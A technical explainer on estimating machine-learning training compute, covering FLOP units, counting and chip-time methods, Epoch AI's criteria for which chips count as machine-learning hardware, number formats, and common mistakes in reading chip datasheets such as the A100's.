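# Identifying Machine-Learning Hardware and Estimating Training Compute

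## Chips, operations and number formats: the background

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a machine-learning model. Researchers use it to compare models built years apart and to forecast the size of future ones, and some AI regulations use it to set thresholds. Developers often don't disclose the figure, so outsiders estimate it from the model's design or the chips used to train it.

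A machine-learning model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, and a rule for combining them with an input to produce an output. A training run is the process that sets those numbers. The computer passes an example through the model (the forward pass), measures how far the output is from the desired one, works back through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass), and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over the whole dataset, sometimes several times, and each complete pass is called an epoch. Almost all of the arithmetic is multiplication and addition, and anyone who knows the model's design and the amount of data can count the operations.

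### Why forecasters track training compute

Much of the current practice goes back to a blog post, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). OpenAI observed that AI advances through better algorithms, more data and more compute, and that only compute is easy to measure. It chose to track the compute used to train each model, rather than the speed of one chip or the capacity of the largest data centre, because it expected that number to correlate best with how powerful the best models are. Its main finding was that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Training compute grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet, an image classifier of 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system of 2017.

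That growth rate, tenfold a year, has not held up. OpenAI had data on about 15 systems. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collected 123 and found a doubling time of about six months since 2010. OpenAI's series ended with AlphaGo Zero, which probably explains part of the gap. AlphaGo Zero used most of its compute on simulated games, and Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, later found that including it and its sibling AlphaGo Master makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. Another analyst, Alex Lyzhov, started from AlphaGo Zero instead. He found that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute, and concluded that growth had stalled.

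The dataset behind the 2022 paper became Epoch AI's database of models, which Epoch AI says now has over 3,500 entries. As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× per year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Such a rate has some predictive value. Epoch AI calculated that growth of 4–5× per year from GPT-3, at 3 × 10²³ operations, would have put the largest model of March 2023 at 1–3 × 10²⁵. That range includes its estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which was released that month.

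Epoch AI calls compute "the best predictor of broad AI capabilities we have", and attributes about two-thirds of a decade's improvement in language models to scale. Compute is a much poorer guide to how important a single piece of research is. Training for the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, took about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations by OpenAI's estimate. One current data-centre chip at full speed could do that many in a little over two hours.

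### Amounts and speeds

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and is used to measure an amount of computation. FLOP/s means FLOP per second and measures speed. People write both "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" for either one, which leads to mistakes.

One chip running for one day shows the difference. The NVIDIA H100, in its SXM5 version, has a peak speed of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for 16-bit matrix arithmetic, according to Epoch AI's table of chip speeds. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the most the chip can do in a day is:

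9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 86,400 s ≈ 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Real training runs achieve only a share of this, known as utilization. Even at the full rate, a single H100 would need about 16,000 years to match the training run of Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers reach this scale by running a great many chips in parallel.

Older papers often use the petaFLOP/s-day, the work of a machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for one day:

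10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 86,400 s = 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

An H100 at peak therefore delivers almost exactly one petaFLOP/s-day per day. OpenAI rounds the unit to 10²⁰ FLOP, as does Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. The rounded figure is 16% too high, which hardly matters for an order-of-magnitude estimate but can make two correct estimates of the same run look different. The notation can be more misleading than the rounding. In OpenAI's calculation for AlexNet, "PF" means a speed on one line (1.58 × 10⁻³ PF per chip) and an amount of computation on the next (500 PF).

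Chip-days are a third way to report a training run, but they are a poor measure of compute on their own because chips differ so much in speed. AlexNet was trained on two GTX 580 gaming cards, each with a peak of about 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s. An H100 can perform about 600 times as many operations in a day as one GTX 580, although the H100 figure is for less precise arithmetic.

### Why a multiply-add counts as two

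The basic step in a neural network is to multiply an input by a parameter and add the product to a running total. Most chips do both in one instruction, the fused multiply-add, which by convention counts as two FLOP. Chip makers use this convention in their datasheets. NVIDIA, for example, calculates peak speed by multiplying the number of cores by the clock frequency and then by two. Epoch AI uses the convention too, so that its operation counts and the makers' speeds are in the same unit.

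Some papers report multiply-adds instead of FLOP, and some profilers, which measure how much arithmetic a program performs, count a fused multiply-add as one FLOP rather than two. The stated unit is not always reliable either. OpenAI's AlexNet calculation lists "0.75 GFLOPS" for a forward pass and then multiplies it by two, so the 0.75 billion are multiply-adds. Copying that figure as FLOP would understate the compute by a factor of two.

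### The two estimation methods

The two standard ways of estimating training compute also come from *AI and compute*. AlexNet is a convenient example because both methods work on it.

For operation counting, OpenAI took 1.2 million images, 90 epochs and 0.75 billion multiply-adds per forward pass. It doubled the result to get FLOP, then tripled it, because a backward pass costs about twice as much as a forward pass:

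1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 × 0.75 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

(OpenAI printed 4.7 × 10¹⁷; the factors it lists give 4.9.) The chip-time method needs no knowledge of the architecture. AlexNet's developers had written that training took five to six days on two GTX 580s, and OpenAI assumed a utilization of 33%:

2 chips × 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 5.5 days × 86,400 s/day × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

OpenAI published results from both methods for four other systems, and they differ by roughly 10 to 40 per cent. When Epoch AI repeated the comparison on models it chose itself, it found no gap larger than a factor of 1.7. This is good evidence that neither method is badly biased, but it comes from models whose developers disclosed enough for both calculations. The error could be much larger for a model with an undisclosed design and a rumoured number of chips. OpenAI aimed only for accuracy within a factor of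 two to three.

The chip-time method uses a speed from the chip's datasheet, but a modern datasheet lists several. The one that applies depends on which part of the chip does the arithmetic and how the chip stores its numbers.

### CPUs, GPUs, TPUs and tensor cores

A central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose processor in every computer. It has a modest number of powerful cores, which are good at varied tasks where each step depends on the one before. Training a neural network means repeating the same simple operation on millions of numbers that mostly don't depend on each other. A graphics processing unit (GPU) suits this far better because it has thousands of small arithmetic units, which engineers designed to calculate the colours of many pixels at once. OpenAI notes that GPUs were uncommon in machine learning before 2012.

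Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) omits graphics functions and devotes most of its arithmetic hardware to multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. A tensor is a grid of numbers with any number of dimensions. Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend chips have a similar purpose. The term "accelerator" covers all of these chips as well as GPUs.

In 2017, GPUs began to include matrix units too. NVIDIA calls them tensor cores, and this report uses that name for equivalent units from any maker. An ordinary GPU core performs one multiply-add per clock tick. A tensor core multiplies two small matrices, fetching each number once and reusing it many times. According to Epoch AI's record, the NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, has 432 tensor cores that run at up to 1,410 MHz and together reach 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 250 multiply-adds per tensor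 core per tick. Its ordinary cores reach 7.8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in FP16, which is also 16 bits wide, a quarter of the tensor cores' speed.

### Number formats

Computers store floating-point numbers in a form similar to scientific notation. In 6.02 × 10²³, the exponent (23) sets the size and the digits (6.02) set the precision. A floating-point format uses one bit for the sign, some bits for the exponent and the rest for the fraction. Adding exponent bits widens the range of numbers the format can represent, while adding fraction bits puts neighbouring numbers closer together.

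| Format | Bits | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Gap between 1 and the next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 64 | 11 | 52 | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| FP32 | 32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| TF32 | 19 | 8 | 10 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.001 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.008 |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.001 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 8 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 |
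| FP4 (E2M1) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |
| INT8 | 8 | none | none | 127 | 1 |

FP64 is the standard for scientific simulation, but neural networks rarely need it. FP32 was the usual choice for training until about 2019. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 covers a wider range of values and FP16 is more precise. A correction of 0.00000001 to a parameter is too small for FP16, which rounds it to zero, but BF16 can represent it. Adding 0.001 to 1 in BF16 gives exactly 1, because the next number it can represent is about 1.008. Training software limits these rounding errors by keeping a more precise copy of the parameters and using the 16-bit format only for the matrix multiplications.

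TF32 combines the range of FP32 with the precision of FP16. Despite its name, it has 19 bits, though each number takes up 32 bits in memory. FP8 comes in two versions, one with more precision and one with more range. FP4 can represent only eight magnitudes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6), so software multiplies each block of FP4 numbers by a shared scale factor. INT8 holds the whole numbers from −128 to 127. Because it is an integer format rather than a floating-point one, datasheets give INT8 speeds in operations per second (OP/s) instead of FLOP/s.

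Shorter numbers make a chip faster for two reasons. The circuit that multiplies the fraction parts of two floating-point numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so several 16-bit multipliers fit in the area of one FP32 multiplier. Memory can also deliver only a limited number of bytes per second, so halving the size of each number doubles how many arrive. On the A100's tensor cores, the peak doubles at each step from 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in TF32 to 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in FP16 or BF16 and 6.2 × 10¹⁴ OP/s in INT8.

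The unit of training compute does not depend on number format. OpenAI counted every addition or multiplication as one operation whatever its precision, and admitted that this makes "FLOP" a slight misnomer. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the part of its documentation that covers counting rules, makes no adjustment for precision either. A run of 10²⁵ operations in FP8 therefore counts the same as a run of 10²⁵ in FP32, even though the FP32 run would take far longer on the same chips.

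### Two questions that depend on each other

Tracking AI progress this way requires knowing which chips count as machine-learning hardware, how fast they are, and how much computation went into each model. Epoch AI keeps one database for chips and another for models. It says the chip database, which dates from 2024, covers over 180 accelerators.

Estimating training compute depends on identifying the hardware, because every chip-time estimate takes its peak speed from a chip record. If a paper reports only that training took 100 A100-days, the compute is at most 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP at the chip's ordinary FP32 speed of 1.9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. At its BF16 tensor-core speed, the maximum is 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 16 times as much. In this example, using the wrong speed from the chip record changes the estimate more than any plausible error in utilization.

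Epoch AI's chip database in turn depends on the model records. One way a chip can qualify for the database is if someone has trained a notable model on it, and the model records provide the evidence. The A100's entry lists dozens of models, from the small Pythia series to GPT-4.

This arrangement can become circular. When a paper doesn't name its hardware, Epoch AI may assume a chip based on the institution and the year, for example that Google used its latest TPU. This guess is reasonable for estimating compute to within a factor of several. But it isn't evidence that anyone used the chip, and it would look like evidence if the model were added to the chip's list. GPT-4 is an intermediate case. Epoch AI's figures for its hardware and training time rest on secondhand reporting, yet the A100's list includes it alongside models whose developers named the chip themselves.

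## Deciding which chips count as machine-learning hardware

Epoch AI starts its chip database with the chips that developers used to train the models in its list of notable models. It then adds chips that have no such record but are "clearly manufactured for ML", which it judges from the maker's description, the number formats the chip supports, or whether the chip belongs to the same family as other machine-learning hardware.

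The database needs to include both chips designed for machine learning and chips with documented use in it. Most chips have no documented use during their first year on the market, and much of early deep learning took place on gaming cards, which were not designed for it.

### Documented use

To qualify this way, a chip needs a public source, usually a paper or model card, that names it as the training hardware for a particular model. The model must also be notable. Epoch AI accepts any one of these grounds:

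- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than a million monthly users
- state-of-the-art performance, normally on a recognised benchmark
- historical significance
- a judgement by Epoch AI's staff that the model matters as much as the others

All of these are properties of the chip model. The maker's intentions and the number of chips don't matter, so two cards in a student's desktop can qualify.

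A chip's use in training notable models is strong evidence that it is machine-learning hardware, but this evidence arrives late. NVIDIA released the A100 in May 2020, and the first notable model in Epoch AI's count for that chip dates from April 2021. The H100 was shipping by October 2022, and its first notable model dates from November 2023. Part of the delay occurs because developers have to install the chips and then train a model, and part because Epoch AI can take months to add a less prominent model to its count.

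Some chips used for training are never recorded, partly because developers of closed models, whose parameters aren't public, often don't name their hardware. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* finds that Epoch AI reports training hardware for only 38% of closed notable models. Epoch AI also prefers to record the version of a model family that used the most compute, so a chip that trained only the smaller versions can go unnoticed.

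The opposite error is to include too many chips. Guessed hardware can cause this, but so can a documented-use criterion taken literally, since it would admit any processor that ever trained a notable model. Epoch AI's model database has 215 entries from before 2010, most of which presumably ran on ordinary CPUs.

### Design for machine learning

Judging what a chip is for means reading the maker's product description, where some terms are more informative than others. "Training" is the most useful, especially beside a quoted training speed. "Inference", which means running a finished model, is equally good evidence that the chip is machine-learning hardware, but not that it can train models. "Data centre" indicates only where the chip is used, and data centres also hold chips for networking and video. "Gaming" and "graphics" suggest that the chip isn't meant for machine learning. "Scientific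 computing" and "high-performance computing" are weak evidence either way, because NVIDIA has long sold the same server GPUs to physicists and AI developers.

When it is unclear whether a chip counts as machine-learning hardware, the software supplied with it can settle the question. A maker that supports PyTorch, the most widely used machine-learning framework, or vLLM, a program for serving language models, expects its customers to run neural networks. For older chips, the equivalent sign is support for Caffe or Theano, two early deep-learning frameworks.

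The form in which a chip is sold also helps show what it is for. A card for a standard PCIe slot fits a desktop or an ordinary server and could be for almost anything. NVIDIA's SXM modules fit only on special server boards that link several GPUs, and few people would buy one for graphics. Some companies build chips for their own data centres and don't sell them. There may be no datasheet for these chips, and the best source is the company's engineering blog.

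Short number formats such as BF16 are further evidence, though NVIDIA's recent gaming cards support them as well.

Chip family is the loosest criterion because Epoch AI doesn't define "family". It could mean a product line, such as NVIDIA's Tesla cards for servers, or an architecture, the circuit design that a maker's chips share for a generation. The Tesla K40, a server card, uses NVIDIA's GK110B GPU, and the GeForce GTX 780, a gaming card, uses the closely related GK110. If a family is an architecture, one server card qualifies every gaming card of its generation.

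In practice the category seems broad. Our World in Data's *Machine Learning Hardware* (2025), which drew on Epoch AI's data in February 2026, includes two low-end workstation cards, the Quadro K1200 and Quadro P600. Someone may have trained a recorded model on them, or Epoch AI may have added them because of their family. They may also have come from a report on US export controls, which Rahman and Owen acknowledge as the source of some of the data.

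Epoch AI's published fields don't show why a chip was included. The closest substitute is the field listing the models trained on each chip. If that field is empty, the chip probably qualified because of its design. Any models listed still need checking, because Epoch AI draws them from its whole model database, not only the notable models.

### The FAQ gives a different rule

Epoch AI repeats the two-step rule on the database's main page but gives a different rule in the FAQ there. Under the FAQ's rule, "GPUs and TPUs" count if developers used them to train a notable model or if major cloud providers rent them out for machine-learning work. The rental criterion replaces the earlier one about design, and CPUs are excluded.

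The two versions differ most clearly on chips that companies keep for themselves. Our World in Data's list includes Microsoft's Maia 100 and Tesla's Dojo D1. Both qualify by design, but under the FAQ each would need either a notable model or a cloud provider willing to rent it out. The versions also differ on new chips, because a clear product announcement is enough to show design, while the FAQ's rule requires waiting until customers can rent the chip. Under the FAQ, a general-purpose GPU whose description doesn't mention machine learning could qualify through rental alone.

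The FAQ also does not define "major". If it means the three largest American cloud companies, a Chinese chip available only on a Chinese cloud would not count. Read literally, "GPUs and TPUs" would also exclude Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend, which are neither, although both are in the database.

The FAQ seems to be right that the data leaves out CPUs. Epoch AI's guide to the data fields allows "CPU" as a chip type, but GDELT Cloud's *ML hardware catalog*, which republishes the data, lists 11 stored types, none of which is plain "CPU". Its "Hybrid CPU" type probably covers products such as AMD's MI300A, a package with both CPU and GPU cores. Leaving out CPUs omits some chips that could reasonably qualify by design, since recent Intel server CPUs include matrix units for BF16 and INT8.

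Epoch AI's descriptions of its database also differ on whether chips that only run models count. When Epoch AI launched the database in 2024, it described the contents as hardware "used to train AI models". The overview in its *Data on Machine Learning Hardware* (2024) also includes chips used to "deploy" models. Epoch AI's changelog records no change to the rule. Its one entry since publication, from October 2026, adds an index of inference performance, which suggests that the database is not meant only for training chips.

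The contents fit the inclusion page better than the FAQ. The guide to the fields uses Meta's MTIA chips as an example, and Meta built those for its own use. The inclusion page's rule, with plain CPUs excluded, is therefore probably the most accurate.

Epoch AI uses a much looser test in its separate dataset of GPU clusters, which covers chips that "can accelerate AI workloads, if used with the right infrastructure and software". Nearly any GPU can do that. The looseness does little harm there, because a cluster must also have at least 1% of the performance of the largest one known when it began operating. (Different thresholds apply before 2017 and after 2024.)

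### One record for each variant

A single chip name often covers several products. The datasheet from NVIDIA (2021) for the A100 lists four:

| Variant | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 PCIe 40 GB | 40 GB | 1,555 GB/s | 250 W |
| A100 PCIe 80 GB | 80 GB | 1,935 GB/s | 300 W |
| A100 SXM 40 GB | 40 GB | 1,555 GB/s | 400 W |
| A100 SXM 80 GB | 80 GB | 2,039 GB/s | 400 W |

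All four A100 versions have the same peak speeds. But the PCIe cards can use NVIDIA's fast NVLink connection only in pairs, while up to 16 SXM modules can share it in one server. Chips in a large training run must exchange data constantly, so two runs on "A100s" can have quite different utilization. With other chips, peak speed also differs between versions. The SXM version of the H100 is about 30% faster in 16-bit arithmetic than the PCIe version, and confusing the two causes an error of that size in a chip-time estimate. Epoch AI therefore asks for a distinct name for each version.

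The records don't match the products exactly. Our World in Data's list also has four A100 entries, but they are the two SXM versions, one PCIe entry and a plain "NVIDIA A100", presumably for papers that give no more detail. The V100, the A100's predecessor, has ten entries if the slightly faster V100S counts. "NVIDIA P100 PCIe 16GB" and "NVIDIA Tesla P100 PCIe 16GB" look like the same product entered twice. Epoch AI's figure of over 180 accelerators is a count of records, so comparing how many chips each company has designed requires merging the variants first.

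### Six chips, step by step

It makes sense to identify the exact chip first, then look for a notable model whose developers name that chip, then read what the chip's maker published about it, and rely on the chip's family only if those sources don't settle the question.

**The A100** clearly counts as machine-learning hardware based on its documented use. Epoch AI had counted 85 notable models trained on it by mid-2025, more than on any other chip. The datasheet alone would also be enough, because NVIDIA describes the A100 as a product for AI, data analytics and high-performance computing, quotes its speed for deep-learning training and inference, and says it supports every major deep-learning framework. The scientific uses in the same document don't disqualify it. The variant still has to be chosen, and if the paper says only "A100", the record that doesn't specify a variant is the accurate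 choice.

**The GeForce GTX 580** is a gaming card that NVIDIA released in 2010, two years before AlexNet. It has no tensor cores, and GeForce is NVIDIA's brand for gamers, so its design does not qualify it as machine-learning hardware. It qualifies because it was used to train AlexNet, which is notable on almost any of the grounds. Any other GeForce card must have trained a notable model of its own, unless the analyst accepts the broad meaning of "family". Our World in Data's list includes many other GeForce cards, up to the RTX 4090.

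**The Tesla K80**, a 2014 server card with two GPUs, shows the danger of relying on one document. NVIDIA advertised it for "scientific computing, seismic processing, and data analytics" in a two-page overview that didn't mention machine learning, although it listed Caffe and Theano as supported applications under data analytics. But the datasheet NVIDIA had issued a month earlier lists "Machine Learning and Data Analytics" first among the card's uses. NVIDIA (2014) also named machine learning first in its press release, and the version in BigDATAwire adds that the card is "optimized for advanced deep learning tasks".

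The K80's hardware suggests a broader purpose, since NVIDIA quotes speeds only for FP32 and for FP64, the format used in scientific simulation. The card hardly fits the description "clearly manufactured for ML", but machine learning was plainly one of its intended markets, and that is enough to include it. It qualifies more easily under the FAQ's rule, because Amazon began renting out K80s in 2016.

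The first TPU seems to be a simple case of a chip built for machine learning that can't train models. Google began using it in its data centres in 2015 to run finished models. It works mainly with 8-bit integers, which are too imprecise for ordinary training. Google didn't sell it or rent it out, and Hugging Face dates Google's supply of training chips from the second version, in 2017. The first TPU qualifies by design if the database covers deployment, but it seems at first to fail the FAQ's rule.

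The first-generation TPU is harder to classify because of AlphaZero, a game-playing system that DeepMind trained in 2017. DeepMind used 5,000 of these chips to generate practice games and a much smaller number of second-generation TPUs to adjust the parameters. Playing the games is inference, but it is also part of the training run, and analysts counted the equivalent games in AlphaGo Zero's training compute. By that logic, the first-generation TPU did help to train a notable model. A record for it should include a note that it can't update parameters, so that nobody uses its peak speed to estimate the compute of an ordinary training run.

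Every generation of **Meta's MTIA** (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator) runs PyTorch and is machine-learning hardware by design, but the family as a whole can't be counted as training chips, despite the name. The first two generations were for inference in ranking and recommendation, the systems that choose what Facebook and Instagram users see. According to Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026), the later MTIA 300 is in production for training such systems, while the MTIA 450 and 500, due in 2027, are designed mainly for generative AI inference.

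Documented use is harder to show. A recommendation model with more than a million monthly users could be notable, but Meta doesn't name one that it trained on the MTIA 300. Without a named model or any rental, MTIA fails the FAQ's rule. Leaving it out would matter, because Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* ranks MTIA first, with up to 2.1 × 10¹² FLOP/s per watt in 16-bit arithmetic, compared with 1.4 × 10¹² for the H100. Epoch AI's guide to the fields also calls MTIA "experimental", which is out of date because Meta has hundreds of thousands of the chips in production.

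**The Ascend 950**, Huawei's newest generation, comes in two versions. Huawei intends the 950PR for recommendation and for prefill, the stage of inference in which a language model processes the prompt. The 950DT is for training and for decode, the stage in which the model generates its answer. The two versions use the same silicon, according to Tom's Hardware, but are packaged with different memory. They need separate records for the same reason the A100's variants do.

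Huawei's description of the Ascend 950PR and 950DT is enough to show that both were designed for machine learning. Earlier Ascend chips also support including them, since Baidu used some alongside NVIDIA chips to train its language model ERNIE 3.0 Titan. Under a training-only rule, the 950DT would clearly qualify, while the 950PR's status would depend on how much weight we gave to the use of earlier Ascend chips for training. TrendForce describes an accelerator card built on the 950PR, the Atlas 350, but selling the chip in this form doesn't affect whether it qualifies.

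Under the FAQ's rule, whether a chip qualifies can depend on the date. TechRadar (2026) reported in June that the 950DT would reach Huawei Cloud later that year. Until then, the chip would need a notable model to qualify. After that, its status depends on whether Huawei Cloud is a major provider.

### Two lists with different purposes

Some researchers need a different list. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) lists commercial accelerators whose peak speed and peak power are public, whether or not anyone has trained a model on them. The survey focuses mainly on inference, partly because military systems in the field depend on it. Its table of about 130 products ranges from sub-watt chips that detect spoken commands to servers that draw kilowatts.

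The survey requires published figures for speed and power, which excludes some real products. Horizon Robotics, a Chinese maker of chips for cars, has released its Journey 5 and 6, but Reuther and colleagues were still waiting for those figures. They also remove many products that makers have discontinued or replaced, so the table reflects the current market more than its history. It has no K80 or GeForce cards. They don't apply these exclusions strictly, however. The table still includes the first TPU, which Google replaced several generations ago, and one of Intel's FPGAs (chips whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure), although the survey no longer covers FPGAs.

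Each row in the table describes a chip, a card or a whole system. The A100 card has one row, and NVIDIA's DGX A100, a server with eight A100s, has another. An average over all rows would therefore mix single chips with machines that contain several.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how much computing power companies have bought, so it needs only the products that dominate the total and can reasonably take shortcuts that would be errors in a catalogue. The method covers the flagship chips of six designers: NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon. (The dataset's FAQ omits Cambricon.) Epoch AI leaves out chips for self-driving cars and gaming GPUs, though it notes that some AI practitioners use gaming GPUs. It also counts sales of the L40, a lesser data-centre GPU, as zero and combines the H200 with the H100.

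Of the six chips above, only the A100 is within the scope of every list:

| Chip | Epoch AI, inclusion page | Epoch AI, FAQ | Reuther and colleagues | Epoch AI, chip sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2022 |
| GTX 580 | Yes, through AlexNet | Yes, through AlexNet | No | No, a gaming card |
| K80 | Yes, by description | Yes, by rental | No | No, too old |
| First TPU | Yes, by design | Only if AlphaZero's games count | Yes | No, too old |
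| MTIA | Yes, by design | No | Yes, first two generations | No, Meta not covered |
| Ascend 950 | Yes, by design | Depends on cloud rental | No, too new | Yes |

A chip's absence from one of these lists is weak evidence that it isn't machine-learning hardware. MTIA is missing from the sales data because of who designed it, and the K80 is missing because of its age.

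## Reading number formats and speeds from a datasheet

A datasheet lists a chip's number formats and speeds in the same few lines, and both are easy to misread. Epoch AI uses the number formats as evidence of what a chip is for, and chip-time estimates of training compute depend on the speeds.

### What a format suggests about a chip's purpose

Number formats with little use outside machine learning are good evidence of a chip's purpose. Google developed BF16 and NVIDIA developed TF32 for neural networks. FP8 and FP4 are too imprecise for most other calculations. If a chip has matrix units for any of these formats, its maker almost certainly expected customers to run neural networks on it.

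Fast FP64 suggests that a chip was designed for scientific computing. Most GPUs can run FP64, so its speed matters more than its presence. The A100's ordinary cores run FP64 at half their FP32 speed, while the RTX 4090, a gaming card, runs it at one sixty-fourth. The A100 also has FP64 tensor cores, which NVIDIA describes as a feature for high-performance computing, so tensor cores don't indicate machine learning unless they work in a short format. Slides from ALCF (2021), the supercomputing centre at Argonne National Laboratory, show the A100 running nine scientific programs 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast as the V100. When a chip has both strong FP64 and BF16 matrix units, its maker probably intended it for both scientific computing and machine learning. On an older card with no short-format units, strong FP64 suggests that it was designed mainly for scientific computing.

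Support for FP16 or INT8 alone doesn't show that a chip was designed for machine learning, because graphics software uses FP16 for colour and lighting, and cameras use 8-bit integers to process images. Support for FP16 in a matrix unit is much stronger evidence. The V100 is clearly a machine-learning chip, and its tensor cores accept only FP16, according to ALCF.

A datasheet may also list a short number format as supported when the chip merely converts the numbers to FP32 and gains no speed. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) excluded from one comparison every GPU that was no faster in a short format than in a longer one, to screen out chips without dedicated hardware. The same check works on a single datasheet. The A100's tensor cores are 16 times as fast in BF16 as its ordinary cores are in FP32, which is only possible with dedicated circuits. Its ordinary cores are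 only twice as fast in BF16 as in FP32, which alone would be weak evidence of dedicated hardware.

The number formats on a datasheet are better evidence of what a chip can compute than of what the product is for. The RTX 4090 is a gaming card, but it has tensor cores for BF16 and FP8 because NVIDIA's gaming cards run neural networks to upscale game images. Identifying a card's purpose therefore also requires the maker's description.

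### Training chips and inference chips

Training needs more precise formats than inference, because a coarse format rounds away small corrections to the parameters. A finished model's parameters don't change, so software can choose a suitable scale for them in advance, and 8-bit integers are often precise enough. If a datasheet gives only INT8 and INT4 speeds, the chip is therefore an inference chip. A chip with listed BF16, FP16 or TF32 matrix speeds can do the arithmetic of training, although too little memory or slow links to other chips may still make it a poor choice. Number formats don't distinguish Huawei's Ascend 950PR from the 950DT, for example, because the two use the same silicon.

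In 2023 the line ran roughly between 16 bits and 8. Epoch AI then described FP32, FP16 and BF16 as training formats and INT8 as a format for some inference work, and noted that training often used higher precision to protect accuracy. (The article also calls INT4 "common in ML training" when it discusses the RTX 4090's value for money. That conflicts with the rest of its account and was not normal practice.)

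Some developers have since trained models in 8-bit and 4-bit formats. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, performed most of the matrix multiplications for its V3 model in FP8. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) compares FP8 with BF16 on two smaller models and finds that the training error differed by less than 0.25%. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes how NVIDIA's researchers trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments, doing most of the arithmetic in FP4. The model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62% for a version trained in FP8.

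An FP8 or FP4 speed on a recent datasheet may therefore be a training speed. But both developers kept sensitive parts of the calculation in longer formats, so a chip with no floating-point format longer than 8 bits is still probably for inference only.

### The A100 record, line by line

Epoch AI's guide to its chip database uses the record for the 40 GB SXM version of the A100 as its example. This table compares the speeds in that record with the ones NVIDIA publishes. TFLOPS means 10¹² FLOP/s, and TOPS means 10¹² OP/s.

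| Field | Epoch AI | NVIDIA | Part of the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 9.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s | 9.7 TFLOPS | Ordinary cores |
| FP32 | 1.9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s | 19.5 TFLOPS | Ordinary cores |
| FP16 | 7.8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s | 78 TFLOPS | Ordinary cores |
| TF32 | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 156 TFLOPS | Tensor cores |
| Tensor-FP16/BF16 | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 312 TFLOPS | Tensor cores |
| INT8 | 6.2 × 10¹⁴ OP/s | 624 TOPS | Tensor cores |
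| INT4 | Blank | 1,248 TOPS | Tensor cores |

The figures agree to within 3%, and the differences come from rounding. For a model trained in BF16, the right speed is 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. A reader who looks for "FP16" and stops at the first match will get a quarter of that, because the field labeled just "FP16" gives the speed of the ordinary cores only.

A chip may support a number format even if the field for it is blank. An early NVIDIA datasheet for the A100 lists INT4 at 1,248 TOPS, but the 2021 version omits that row, so anyone working from the later version would leave INT4 blank. A number in the combined "Tensor-FP16/BF16" field doesn't show that a chip supports BF16, because the V100's FP16 speed goes there even though its tensor cores can't use BF16. The guide in Epoch AI's documentation describes no field for FP8 or FP4, so for recent chips those speeds have to come from the datasheet.

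All of these speeds are upper limits, which NVIDIA calculates at the boost clock, the highest frequency the chip normally reaches. The A100's boost clock is 1,410 MHz. At its base clock of 1,095 MHz, the BF16 peak would be about 242 TFLOPS, 22% lower. Utilization is a share of the published peak, so it already includes the effect of a slower clock, and an estimate doesn't need a separate correction.

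### Common misreadings and their size

Suppose a developer trained a model in BF16 on A100s. The table shows how far each wrong figure is from the correct peak speed of 312 TFLOPS. A chip-time estimate is proportional to peak speed, so it would be wrong by the same factor.

| Figure used by mistake | Value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, tensor, with sparsity | 624 TFLOPS | 2× too high |
| INT8, tensor | 624 TOPS | 2× too high |
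| INT8, tensor, with sparsity | 1,248 TOPS | 4× too high |
| FP16, eight-chip board, with sparsity | 5,000 TFLOPS | 16× too high |
| TF32, tensor | 156 TFLOPS | 2× too low |
| FP16, ordinary cores | 78 TFLOPS | 4× too low |
| BF16, ordinary cores | 39 TFLOPS | 8× too low |
| FP32, ordinary cores | 19.5 TFLOPS | 16× too low |

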